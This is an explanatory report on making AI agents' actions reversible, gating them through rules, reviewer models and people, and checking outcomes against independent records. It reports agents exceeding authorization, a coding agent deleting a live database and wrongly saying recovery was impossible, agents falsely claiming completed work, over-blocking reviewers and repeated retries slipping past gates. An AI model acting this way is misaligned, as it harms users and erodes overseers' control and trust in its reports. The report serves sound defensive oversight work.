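Reversibility also determines how easily an agent can change course. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who revises a request while the agent is already working on it. They sort actions into four classes and work out what each costs if it conflicts with the new request:

- An idempotent action, in their usage, changes nothing in the world, such as reading a file. It costs nothing to undo. (This is narrower than the usual sense, as in the idempotency keys that prevent double payments.)
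- A reversible action has an exact inverse, such as deleting a file the agent has just created. The cost is that of the inverse, which is usually small.
- A compensable action has no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. Some cost is unavoidable.
- An irreversible action has no inverse and no affordable compensation, so the agent can't fully satisfy the new request.

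The proof of this proposition only applies the definitions, so the result depends on classifying the actions correctly. The proposition still implies that a better model can't reduce these losses once the action has happened, and that reducing them requires different tools or a different order of steps.

The total cost of a revision is the cost of compensation plus the cost of the discarded work. Suppose an agent is organising a dinner, and each step uses $1 of computing. It saves a guest list, books an indoor room with a $40 cancellation fee, and orders a cake with a $15 cancellation fee. The user then asks to move the dinner outdoors. Under Zhai and colleagues' rule, the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and rolls back to just before it. It therefore keeps the guest list and cancels both the room and the cake, which costs $55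 in fees and $2 in lost work, for a total of $57. Starting over would cost $58, and cancelling only the room would cost $41.

The researchers prove that their rule is optimal, but only among plans that choose one point and undo everything after it. Such a plan cancels the cake order even though nothing was wrong with it. If the agent had ordered the cake before booking the room, the rule would also have cost $41. If it had ordered the cake first and then placed a free hold on the room instead of booking it, the cost would have been $1. With a non-refundable room, the money would have been lost whatever the agent did.

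Zhai and colleagues tested the rule with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, and had another model score the results from 1 to 5. The rule scored 3.07 and starting again scored 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance. But the rule discarded only 0.78 finished steps per run, while starting again discarded 11.41. Carrying on without undoing anything scored 2.78, and an agent that knew the final request from the beginning scored 3.79, so even a good recovery did not make up for the late change. The rule discarded so few steps probably because the revision tended to arrive soon after the action it contradicted, when there was little later work to undo.

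### Searching for an undo before acting

In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), software looks for a way to undo a tool call before the call runs. Someone first lists the tools that change things. For each one, the list gives a tool that exactly reverses it, a condition under which it can be reversed, or a tool that compensates for it, along with the resulting loss. The list also marks tools that use something up or send something outside.

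When the agent proposes calls, the software works backwards from the last one and looks for an undo for each. Every undo gets a score from 0 to 1, based on the list author's confidence in the entry and, for a compensation, on the share lost. An entry with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of one tenth scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The sequence of undos gets the lowest score among its steps. The software refuses the calls if it can't complete that sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

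Kang and colleagues tried this gate in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models, most of them small. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The four models that had been weakest at airline bookings improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest losses were in the shop, where gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate most often blocked returns and exchanges there, which are what many customers contact a shop about.

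Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a separate test with one model, the researchers kept only the exact inverses on the list. The airline has none, so the gate refused almost every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full list. A weak model that often makes the wrong booking may do better if it books less. The task score also does not measure safety, because nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have done harm. The shop results suggest that an agent should not refuse an action only because it is irreversible. If a customer has asked for a return, the agent should check that it has the right order and then go ahead.

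### Compensation

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a later action may still offset the effect. Database researchers studied this in the 1980s because long jobs were delaying short ones. A database normally runs a job as a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, and other transactions may have to wait for the data it is using. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a saga, with other jobs running in between. The database system guarantees that either all the transactions in a saga succeed or compensating transactions run to amend the effects of the ones that completed.

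For example, an agent arranging a business trip might book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If there are no cars, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Meanwhile, other people can see the half-finished trip. Another traveller may have found the hotel full and gone elsewhere, and cancelling the room doesn't bring that traveller back. *Sagas* accepts this in exchange for shorter waits. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* adds that compensation should preserve later work that depended on the original transaction, so the result may differ from what would have happened without that transaction. Compensation can therefore be better than restoring a full copy, which would erase what other people have done since.

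In a saga, the database system guarantees that the compensation will run. Agents mostly use outside services that don't guarantee this. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. An agent that can book a room may not be allowed to cancel it. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each compensating step safe to repeat in case it fails partway. The software-architecture site arc42 describes a timing problem in which a charge times out, leads to a refund, and then goes through after the refund.

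*Atomix* (2026), a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, labels each effect of an abandoned job to show what is left to clean up. An effect is clean if its compensation succeeded, leaked if it was irreversible and had already gone out, and unresolved if its compensation failed or left a cost behind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, describes rollback as the rarest capability it examined, and the reversal of outside effects such as payments as rarer still.

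Choosing the right order for the steps can reduce how much needs compensating. In the business trip, the agent should send the client an itinerary only after it has confirmed all three bookings, because it can cancel a hotel but can't unsend an email. Compensation is weaker than prevention for payments, messages and disclosures, according to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026). *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) explains that other people may react to an effect in ways the agent's software can neither observe nor undo. The software can still control whether and when they see the effect.

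### Making an action easier to undo

Soft deletion hides something at first and destroys it later. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* how Railway does this for volumes. The system marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, it clears the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data at the scheduled time.

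The code in Abdelwahab's post also deletes a volume immediately, with no undo window, if the request doesn't ask for a delay or if it lacks the user's identity or the number of the change being applied. A reviewer should test the undo through the same route the agent would use.

An undo window also requires someone to notice the mistake in time. With a 48-hour window, a deletion at six on Friday evening becomes permanent at six on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone is back at work. A warning email is of little use if it goes to a mailbox that the agent tidies. The agent also shouldn't be able to end the window early. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps items for 30 days, but users can empty it at any time, so the 30 days offer no protection against an agent whose credential lets it do the same.

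If a service has no undo window, a copy made just before the action can serve the same purpose. Claude Code copies a file before changing it with its editing tools, so the user can rewind the change. According to Anthropic, the rewind generally doesn't cover changes made through the command line or by sub-agents. The same edit can therefore be R1 or R4, depending on how it is made. Copies made by the storage system cover all of these methods, provided the agent can't delete the copies and somebody has tried restoring one.

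Drafts and delays keep an effect private while someone checks it. An agent that leaves a reply in the drafts folder hasn't disclosed anything. A ten-minute delay before sending gives the owner a chance to stop the message, but only if the owner is watching. *Cordon* (2026) similarly holds back all of an agent's effects outside its own machine until the whole job has passed its checks, and offers true rollback only for local changes.

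Holding back an action doesn't work when the next step needs its result. An agent can't put a booking reference in an itinerary until it has made the booking. The release can also fail halfway, for example if the first of two held payments goes through and the second doesn't. As *Atomix* acknowledges, software that sits above several separate services can't ensure that either all of them act or none do.

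Railway's dashboard stages changes to a project, collecting them in a list that the user can inspect and partly discard before anything takes effect. Abdelwahab sums up the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Staging restrains an agent only if someone else has to apply the changes.

All these methods have drawbacks. Holding an action back delays the work, copies take up storage, and a customer who asks a company to erase personal data doesn't want it kept in a trash folder. The methods also make an action's level depend on time. A volume deletion with a tested 48-hour recovery window might count as R1 on the first day, but it is R4 on the third.

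### Harm from many small steps

Rating whether each call can be undone separately misses harm that accumulates. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, three of the strongest models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of a quarter of the document's content. Their errors were few but severe, and compounded without alerting anyone. Newer models may do better. A user with a version history could have undone any of those edits right after it happened. By the twentieth edit, good changes have been made on top of bad ones, and restoring the first version would discard both.

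*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern on a larger scale, where harm builds up over many uses and decisions and no single event reveals it. Suppose the newsletter agent wrongly archives one personal letter a week. The owner can move any letter back in seconds, but only once they know it is missing. After a year, about fifty people have had no reply, and moving their letters back doesn't change what they have concluded from the silence.

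A limit on the running total prevents some of this. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* proposes a budget that agents divide among themselves when they delegate work. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an action took effect, the action still counts against the budget, so repeated attempts can't push the group over the total. This works for things software can count, such as money or deletions. Errors in a document have no such unit, so a person can instead approve a version from time to time, and the harness can show all the changes since that version, not just the latest edit.

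## Approval gates: who or what decides before the action runs

Undo windows and saved copies don't help once a payment or an email has gone out, so such actions need approval before they run. At an approval gate, the harness holds a proposed action until a rule, a second model or a person allows it.

People can review gated actions only if there are few of them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In their draft ratings, Waghmare and Sufi put about a fifth of the available tools at the irreversible level, so agents apparently make most of their calls with the other tools.

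The 0.8% is a rough estimate, partly because Claude had no data on what the customer's systems did with a call and so could not distinguish a real trade from a simulated one. The sample also counts calls rather than agents, so it gives a lot of weight to long coding jobs with many small edits. An agent that answers customers' emails, by contrast, might do something irreversible in every task. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having some human involvement, but Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none.

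### From proposal to record

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices proposes to pay a supplier $4,200. The gate has to catch this request outside the model, in the harness or at the payment service, and the agent must have no other way to pay. Actions can easily go around a gate, as Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) showed by testing Claude Code in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits inside the project folder, which Claude Code let through without review by design. In 51 of those edits, the agent exceeded what the user had authorized.

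The gate then classifies the action, which determines who decides. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The agent performs some alone, performs others and notifies an operator, and waits for approval of the rest. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that fixed rules make the final classification. If a model classified the payment, text in the invoice could influence it to mark the payment as low-risk, and no reviewer would see the request.

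The reviewer should see the exact request the software will send, including the amount and the recipient's account number. An agent's summary, such as "pay the March invoice", would hide a changed account number.

Even the exact text of a command may not tell an approver what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that tells a build tool to clean up and recompile. In one project it deletes only temporary files, while in another, with a different build file, it deletes the source code and its history. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, shows a reviewer model what changed, and then keeps or discards the result.

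In tests on 102 tasks where an innocent-looking tool did hidden damage, 62.7% ended in harm with Claude Code's own reviewer and 6.9% with Caper. Seeing a command's effects also reduced false alarms. The reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of these tasks when it read only the conversation and the command, but 1.0% when it also saw what the command had done. A gate can't test the $4,200 payment this way, because a trial run would send the money.

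An approval has to cover one exact request. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a $4,200 payment and send $42,000, or pay twice on one approval. Software can store a hash of the request with the approval and refuse any request whose hash differs. The approval should also work only once and expire soon, since circumstances change. Codex, for example, lets users overrule its automated reviewer, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the override applies only to the exact action the reviewer denied, for one retry in the same context.

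Circumstances can change even before an approval expires. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invoice whose supplier is added to a blocklist after the payment is approved. The request is the same and the approval hasn't expired, so only rechecking the supplier's status just before payment would catch the problem. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to a particular version of the task's state and rejects it if that state has changed. It also marks the approval as used before it executes the action, so a crash in between can't make the approval valid again.

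The gate should send the request itself, because an agent that holds the payment credential can bypass the gate. Execution can still produce effects that nobody approved. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, marking an invoice as paid triggers a database rule that adds a notification. EffectMatch compares the database's changes with what the application approved before they become final, and cancels them all if they differ. In tests on 206 business tasks, it preserved every clean run and prevented every incorrect change. With a remote payment service, it can't check changes before they become final, so it can only flag a mismatch afterwards and stop the steps that depend on the payment.

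Finally, the gate records the request, the decision, who made it and when. Without that record, nobody could later tell a payment that a person approved from one that bypassed the gate. The times can also reveal careless review, since someone who approves every request within two seconds probably isn't reading them.

### When nobody answers

The reviewer may be asleep when a request arrives. If the gate released payments after an hour of silence, it would approve everything the agent proposed at night, and an attacker would only have to pick the right hour. The two possible mistakes are also unequal, because a payment held by mistake can go out in the morning, while one released by mistake may be gone for good. Silence therefore has to count as refusal. AWS recommends a time limit, then a second reviewer, then a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action. (An undo window treats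 silence as consent, which is acceptable only because the action stays reversible until the window closes.)

The same rule applies when a model returns no verdict, and it can block legitimate work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, replaced the model behind Claude Code's reviewer with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5. It refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reviewer's second, more careful stage. Claude Code counts a missing verdict as a block, so the reviewer missed only 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions, down from 10. A company that tracked only misses would have seen an improvement, but the reviewer also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

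Delaying some actions, such as cutting off a connection that is leaking data, causes harm, so the owner should authorize them in advance. The system should also tell the agent whether its request was refused or simply went unanswered. Codex, for example, tells its agent that a timeout does not prove the action is unsafe.

An approval gate also has to work when an agent retries a refused action. If a reviewer missed 11% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent that proposed the same dangerous action three times would get it through about 30% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but the chance still grows with repeated attempts. Claude Code hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews.

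### An early division of labour

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, July 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. The prototype combines a rule, a model and a person to decide whether an action runs. Its developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user to approve an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and runs one that never is, such as scrolling, without asking. For an action that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a second model judges whether the user has to approve it.

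This limits how often the user is interrupted, but it relies heavily on the "maybe" label. Almost every consequential action in a browser happens through a click, so in practice a model decides whether the user is asked about a purchase. Under AWS's advice, a fixed rule would decide instead, for example by sending every click on a payment page to the user.

### The case for a person

The person who made a request knows what it meant, and models often misjudge this. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, to review actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines dangerous actions that the classifier let through. In most of them, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not obviously agreed to let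 it overwrite the project's shared history. The user could have settled this with a one-word answer. A person can also answer for the decision afterwards, and may know things that no log contains, such as that the supplier rang this morning about a fraud.

People reject requests more often when the question is worth thinking about. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes up once and concerns the user's goal, while a permission request may be one of dozens that afternoon and involve a command the user has never heard of.

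The 97% approval rate for permission requests doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, so a high approval rate can occur without boredom. Testing whether people read the prompts requires showing them a dangerous request whose correct answer is known.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's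 rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. So the commands that the classifier missed were also harder than average for people to catch, and a tired person reviewing what the classifier lets through adds almost no protection.

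The study probably understates how careful people are with their own systems. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Each tester also met only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points, rather than the same people as they tire. The study also doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation wears people out, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful with their own systems than in the study to match the classifier.

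Data from real use also favors auto mode over manual approval, but this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

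### Standing approvals

Users who tire of prompts can also switch them off. A standing approval lets the harness run future actions of a given type without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands. Anthropic puts the share who allow any shell command at 5%, and the share who allow anything run through a general programming language such as Python at another 43%. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, because a Python program can do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

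OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command that begins with "python". One of them had also given Codex standing approval to start a second copy of itself that could act without any approvals.

A user who grants a standing approval decides in advance, knowing much less about what the agent will do than they would at the moment of action. AWS advises tying each approval to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, recording it, and making it revocable. High-risk actions should either be ineligible for standing approval or need reconfirmation at set intervals. While auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest approval rules, so the commands they cover still go to the classifier.

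In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works for mistakes that someone can reverse, but it is too late to interrupt the agent once a payment has gone through.

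### The case for a second model

A model reviewing approval requests answers within seconds, is available at night, and reads the five-hundredth request as carefully as the first. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review, in which a separate agent's only job is to judge Codex's requests to leave its sandbox. Unlike the agent doing the task, this reviewer has no reason to treat an approval as an obstacle.

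In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review decided them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI used synthetic cases to measure what Auto-review misses because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent went too far while trying to help, and 99.3% of the actions in the main prompt-injection test. OpenAI warns that this does not guarantee security, and that its own testers found commands the reviewer had wrongly approved. The reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. A deliberately deceptive model could act inside the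 sandbox or make a request that looks harmless, so OpenAI recommends other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running with Auto-review. This gap reflects the agents more than the reviewers, because with the safeguards off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review and its sandbox together cut successful attacks by about 70%, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

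When dangerous actions are rare, a reviewer's false alarms can outnumber its correct blocks. Suppose one in every 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, and the reviewer blocks 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic measured that 0.4% rate on its employees' ordinary traffic. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would block about 9 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. These false alarms are tolerable as long as the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

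### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

The worst result for auto mode comes from Ji and colleagues, who tested an early version in spring 2026 and found that it allowed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization (115 of 142). They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling stale jobs or deleting old code branches, and varied how vague each request was about its target and how many things it might affect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests.

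Anthropic's 17% figure for the early version is based on 52 real actions by its employees' agents, each of which an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged later. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also excludes any overreach that nobody noticed, which may make the result look better than it should.

Unreviewed file edits explain part of the gap. The classifier still allowed 64 of the 91 actions it reviewed that exceeded the authorization (70%), and it blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate ones. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the requests, in which Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as a user's own job next to a colleague's with a similar name. They caution that their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's.

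In a November retest, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents. The reviewers allowed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex, and they blocked legitimate actions at statistically similar rates. These requests were hard because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that only their own files counted, so the reviewer couldn't have known that other people's files were out of scope.

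The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its scope, and had the same reviewers judge the same actions again. This time the reviewers allowed 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked only 2% or 3% of the legitimate ones. When the agents redid all the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stronger reviewer models had no such effect. Without the added sentence, a stronger model in Codex missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual one missed 77.

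The 81% mostly measures what happens when users leave their limits unstated, and the 17% measures what happened in one company's ordinary work, so neither is a fixed property of the reviewer. The improvement in the retest is also a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, and a real user would forget something.

Even with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer in one run approved 16 of the 30 out-of-scope actions it had rated as poorly authorized but only medium-risk. A gate should refuse unauthorized actions even when the likely damage is small.

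A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what it is shown. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's text. Without those results, it may lack the information to identify what an action refers to. For example, a command to cancel a job contains only a number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. In a separate comparison across nine models, with the scope stated, reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. The harness could get most of that benefit by looking up the job's owner and giving the reviewer that one fact.

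### The case for a fixed rule

A fixed rule gives the same answer no matter how tired the reviewer is or how persuasive the agent is. Anyone can read it and test it in advance, and it doesn't need retesting each time the model changes. In OpenAI's snapshot, rules about files and network access settled 9,280 of the 10,000 actions before any reviewer saw them. The model decided 720 and people decided 3.

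Some vendors describe an instruction to a model as if it were a fixed rule. Anthropic's "hard denies" are categories of action, such as sending code or secrets to an outside address, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. This removes the classifier's discretion about consent, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category, which a block on outgoing traffic doesn't require.

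Rules work poorly when the terms they check don't reveal the harm. Wu and colleagues tested a checker called CARE, which matches commands against fixed patterns and sends unclear cases to a model. Of their 102 tasks with hidden damage, 69.6% ended in harm with CARE and 71.6% with no approval step. When a rule is too strict, frustrated users turn it off. OpenAI says it built Auto-review partly because people tired of the sandbox's limits switched to a mode that enforced none of them. A rule should therefore forbid only what no legitimate task requires, or what the owner is willing to do by hand.

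### Matching the action to the decider

These results suggest the following division:

| Action | Example | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| No task requires it, and software can recognise it | Deleting the company's backups | A fixed rule forbids it |
| Easy to undo and confined to the workspace | Editing a file that has a saved copy | A fixed rule allows it |
| Frequent, and crosses the boundary with limited harm | Downloading a software package | A second model |
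| Rare, irreversible and dependent on what the owner meant | Paying a supplier for the first time | A person, whatever the model concludes |
| Irreversible but constant | Replying to customers | A second model, within fixed limits on recipients and numbers |

A fixed rule, rather than the model's verdict, should send rare, irreversible actions to a person for approval. A person who sees only what the model has blocked can approve actions blocked by mistake, but can't catch harmful ones the model allowed. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, although auto mode is now the standard setting on every plan.

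The number of prompts per person also needs a limit. If an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and 0.8% are irreversible, it will ask for approval about 8 times a day. Someone who oversees six such agents would get about 48 requests a day, close to the number at which testers in Anthropic's study were stopping only one dangerous command in twenty. That threshold comes from a single study of prompts within one session, so a company should find its own by occasionally planting a harmless test request and checking whether anyone refuses it. The agent can also submit several related actions as one plan, since users seem to examine plans more closely.

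Replies to customers are the hardest actions to gate because nobody can unsend them and there are too many for a person to read. A company can cap how many messages the agent may send in an hour, have a person approve the standard wording, and have a model check each reply against the customer's question. Some bad replies will still go out, so the company has to decide beforehand whether it can accept them.

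Each of these deciders works better when the owner has written down the scope. For the invoice agent, one sentence might be enough: pay only suppliers on the approved list, only for invoices that match an order, and never more than $5,000 at a time. Software can enforce all three conditions, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the invoice is genuine.

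## External sources of truth: checking what happened without relying on the agent

An approval gate shows that someone allowed the invoice agent to pay a supplier $4,200, but not that the supplier received the money. The bank may have rejected the payment or made it twice, and the agent might report "invoice paid" either way. To find out, somebody has to check a record that doesn't depend on the agent.

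A record is an external source of truth if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent can't write, edit or delete it.
2. The agent doesn't choose which part of it people read.
3. Its contents don't come from the agent's own report.
4. It is recent enough to include the effects of the action.

It is easy to overlook that the agent is choosing what people read, because everything it shows them may be true. An agent that has emptied the wrong database table can query a different table and paste in the genuine result. Here is how some common candidates do:

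| Candidate | Is it an external source of truth? |
|---|---|
| The agent's summary | No. It is the report that needs checking. |
| A log the agent can edit | No. |
| A log the harness keeps out of the agent's reach | Yes for which calls the agent made, but not for what those calls did at an outside service. |
| Tests the agent wrote | No. The agent decided what they check. |
| A second model reading the transcript | No. Its verdict rests largely on what the agent wrote and chose to look at. |
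| A database query | Yes, if someone else writes it and runs it on the live database. |
| The bank's ledger | Yes, once the payment has had time to appear. |
| A customer's reply | Sometimes. "Thanks for the refund" may only repeat what the agent told the customer. "It hasn't arrived" is better evidence, unless the agent filters the mailbox. |

### The Replit rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything.

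Lemkin then asked whether the data could be recovered. In posts from 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He later added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean that he started the rollback himself.

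Replit's quick-start guide was already available and was a better source than the agent, which hadn't written it and couldn't edit it. The Stack points out that the guide described a rollback feature that also reverts database changes. That gave Lemkin a reason to try a rollback, but the guide only described what the product was supposed to do, so he would have to check the restored data to know whether the rollback had worked.

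SaaStr describes the false claim as deception, though it puts "lied" in quotation marks. It also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which would be enough to explain the false answer. For someone deciding whether to give up on a database, a confident guess can do as much damage as a lie. Replit has since given the agent that documentation and separated test databases from live ones. The agent's answers about recovery should now be more accurate, but they still aren't independent confirmation of whether a database can be recovered.

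### A genuine record, misread

Checking an outside record can also mislead people who don't know how the record works. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway customer meirelon complained that a leftover storage volume had survived five attempts to delete it. Railway's command-line program and its API both reported success each time, but the volume still appeared in the list, so the customer concluded that the success messages were false.

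The deletions had worked. An automated reply from Railway explained that a deleted volume stays in the list until its 48-hour undo window closes. The customer withdrew the main complaint but suggested that the message mention the 48 hours, which would have cleared up the confusion at the first attempt.

The list met all four conditions, and the customer was right not to trust a success message, but didn't know what "listed" meant. Repeating a deletion did no harm here, but software that treated a pending payment as failed and retried it under a new key could pay twice. Anyone relying on a record should first find out how it represents an action that has started but not finished, ideally by running a harmless test action and watching the record change.

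### How often agents report work they didn't do

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the systems they worked on. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that doesn't appear in the database. In 616 of 9,876 simulated customer-service runs (about 6%), agents claimed a success that hadn't happened. These made up 36% of all failed runs. The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that the action should have worked, without checking that it had.

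False success made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani treats this difference cautiously because telecoms was the only such domain and produced just 15 cases. The difference is consistent with agents making fewer false claims when someone else can check.

Having another model read the transcript did not reliably catch false successes in Advani's tests. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts and scored them by how often they ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best judge scored 0.64, and giving it the full task specification didn't help. Judges tended to treat confident language as evidence of completion, but removing everything the agent had written didn't make them reliable. A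 simple program trained on word patterns scored about 0.83. When each method flagged a tenth of the runs, the program caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

All the judges are old, and newer ones may do better. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the word-pattern program's verdict in 20–25% of cases, and half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The program could still help a company decide which runs to compare with the database first.

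Newer models show the same tendency on a different kind of task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 models to review sets of files, such as a billing program's code or a collection of proofs. Every set fitted within the model's input limit. The researchers used the log of tool calls to identify which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

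Agents reviewing sets of files left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final report either claimed to cover everything or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of such misleading reports, at 59%, and GPT-5.6 Luna the highest, at 96%. The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

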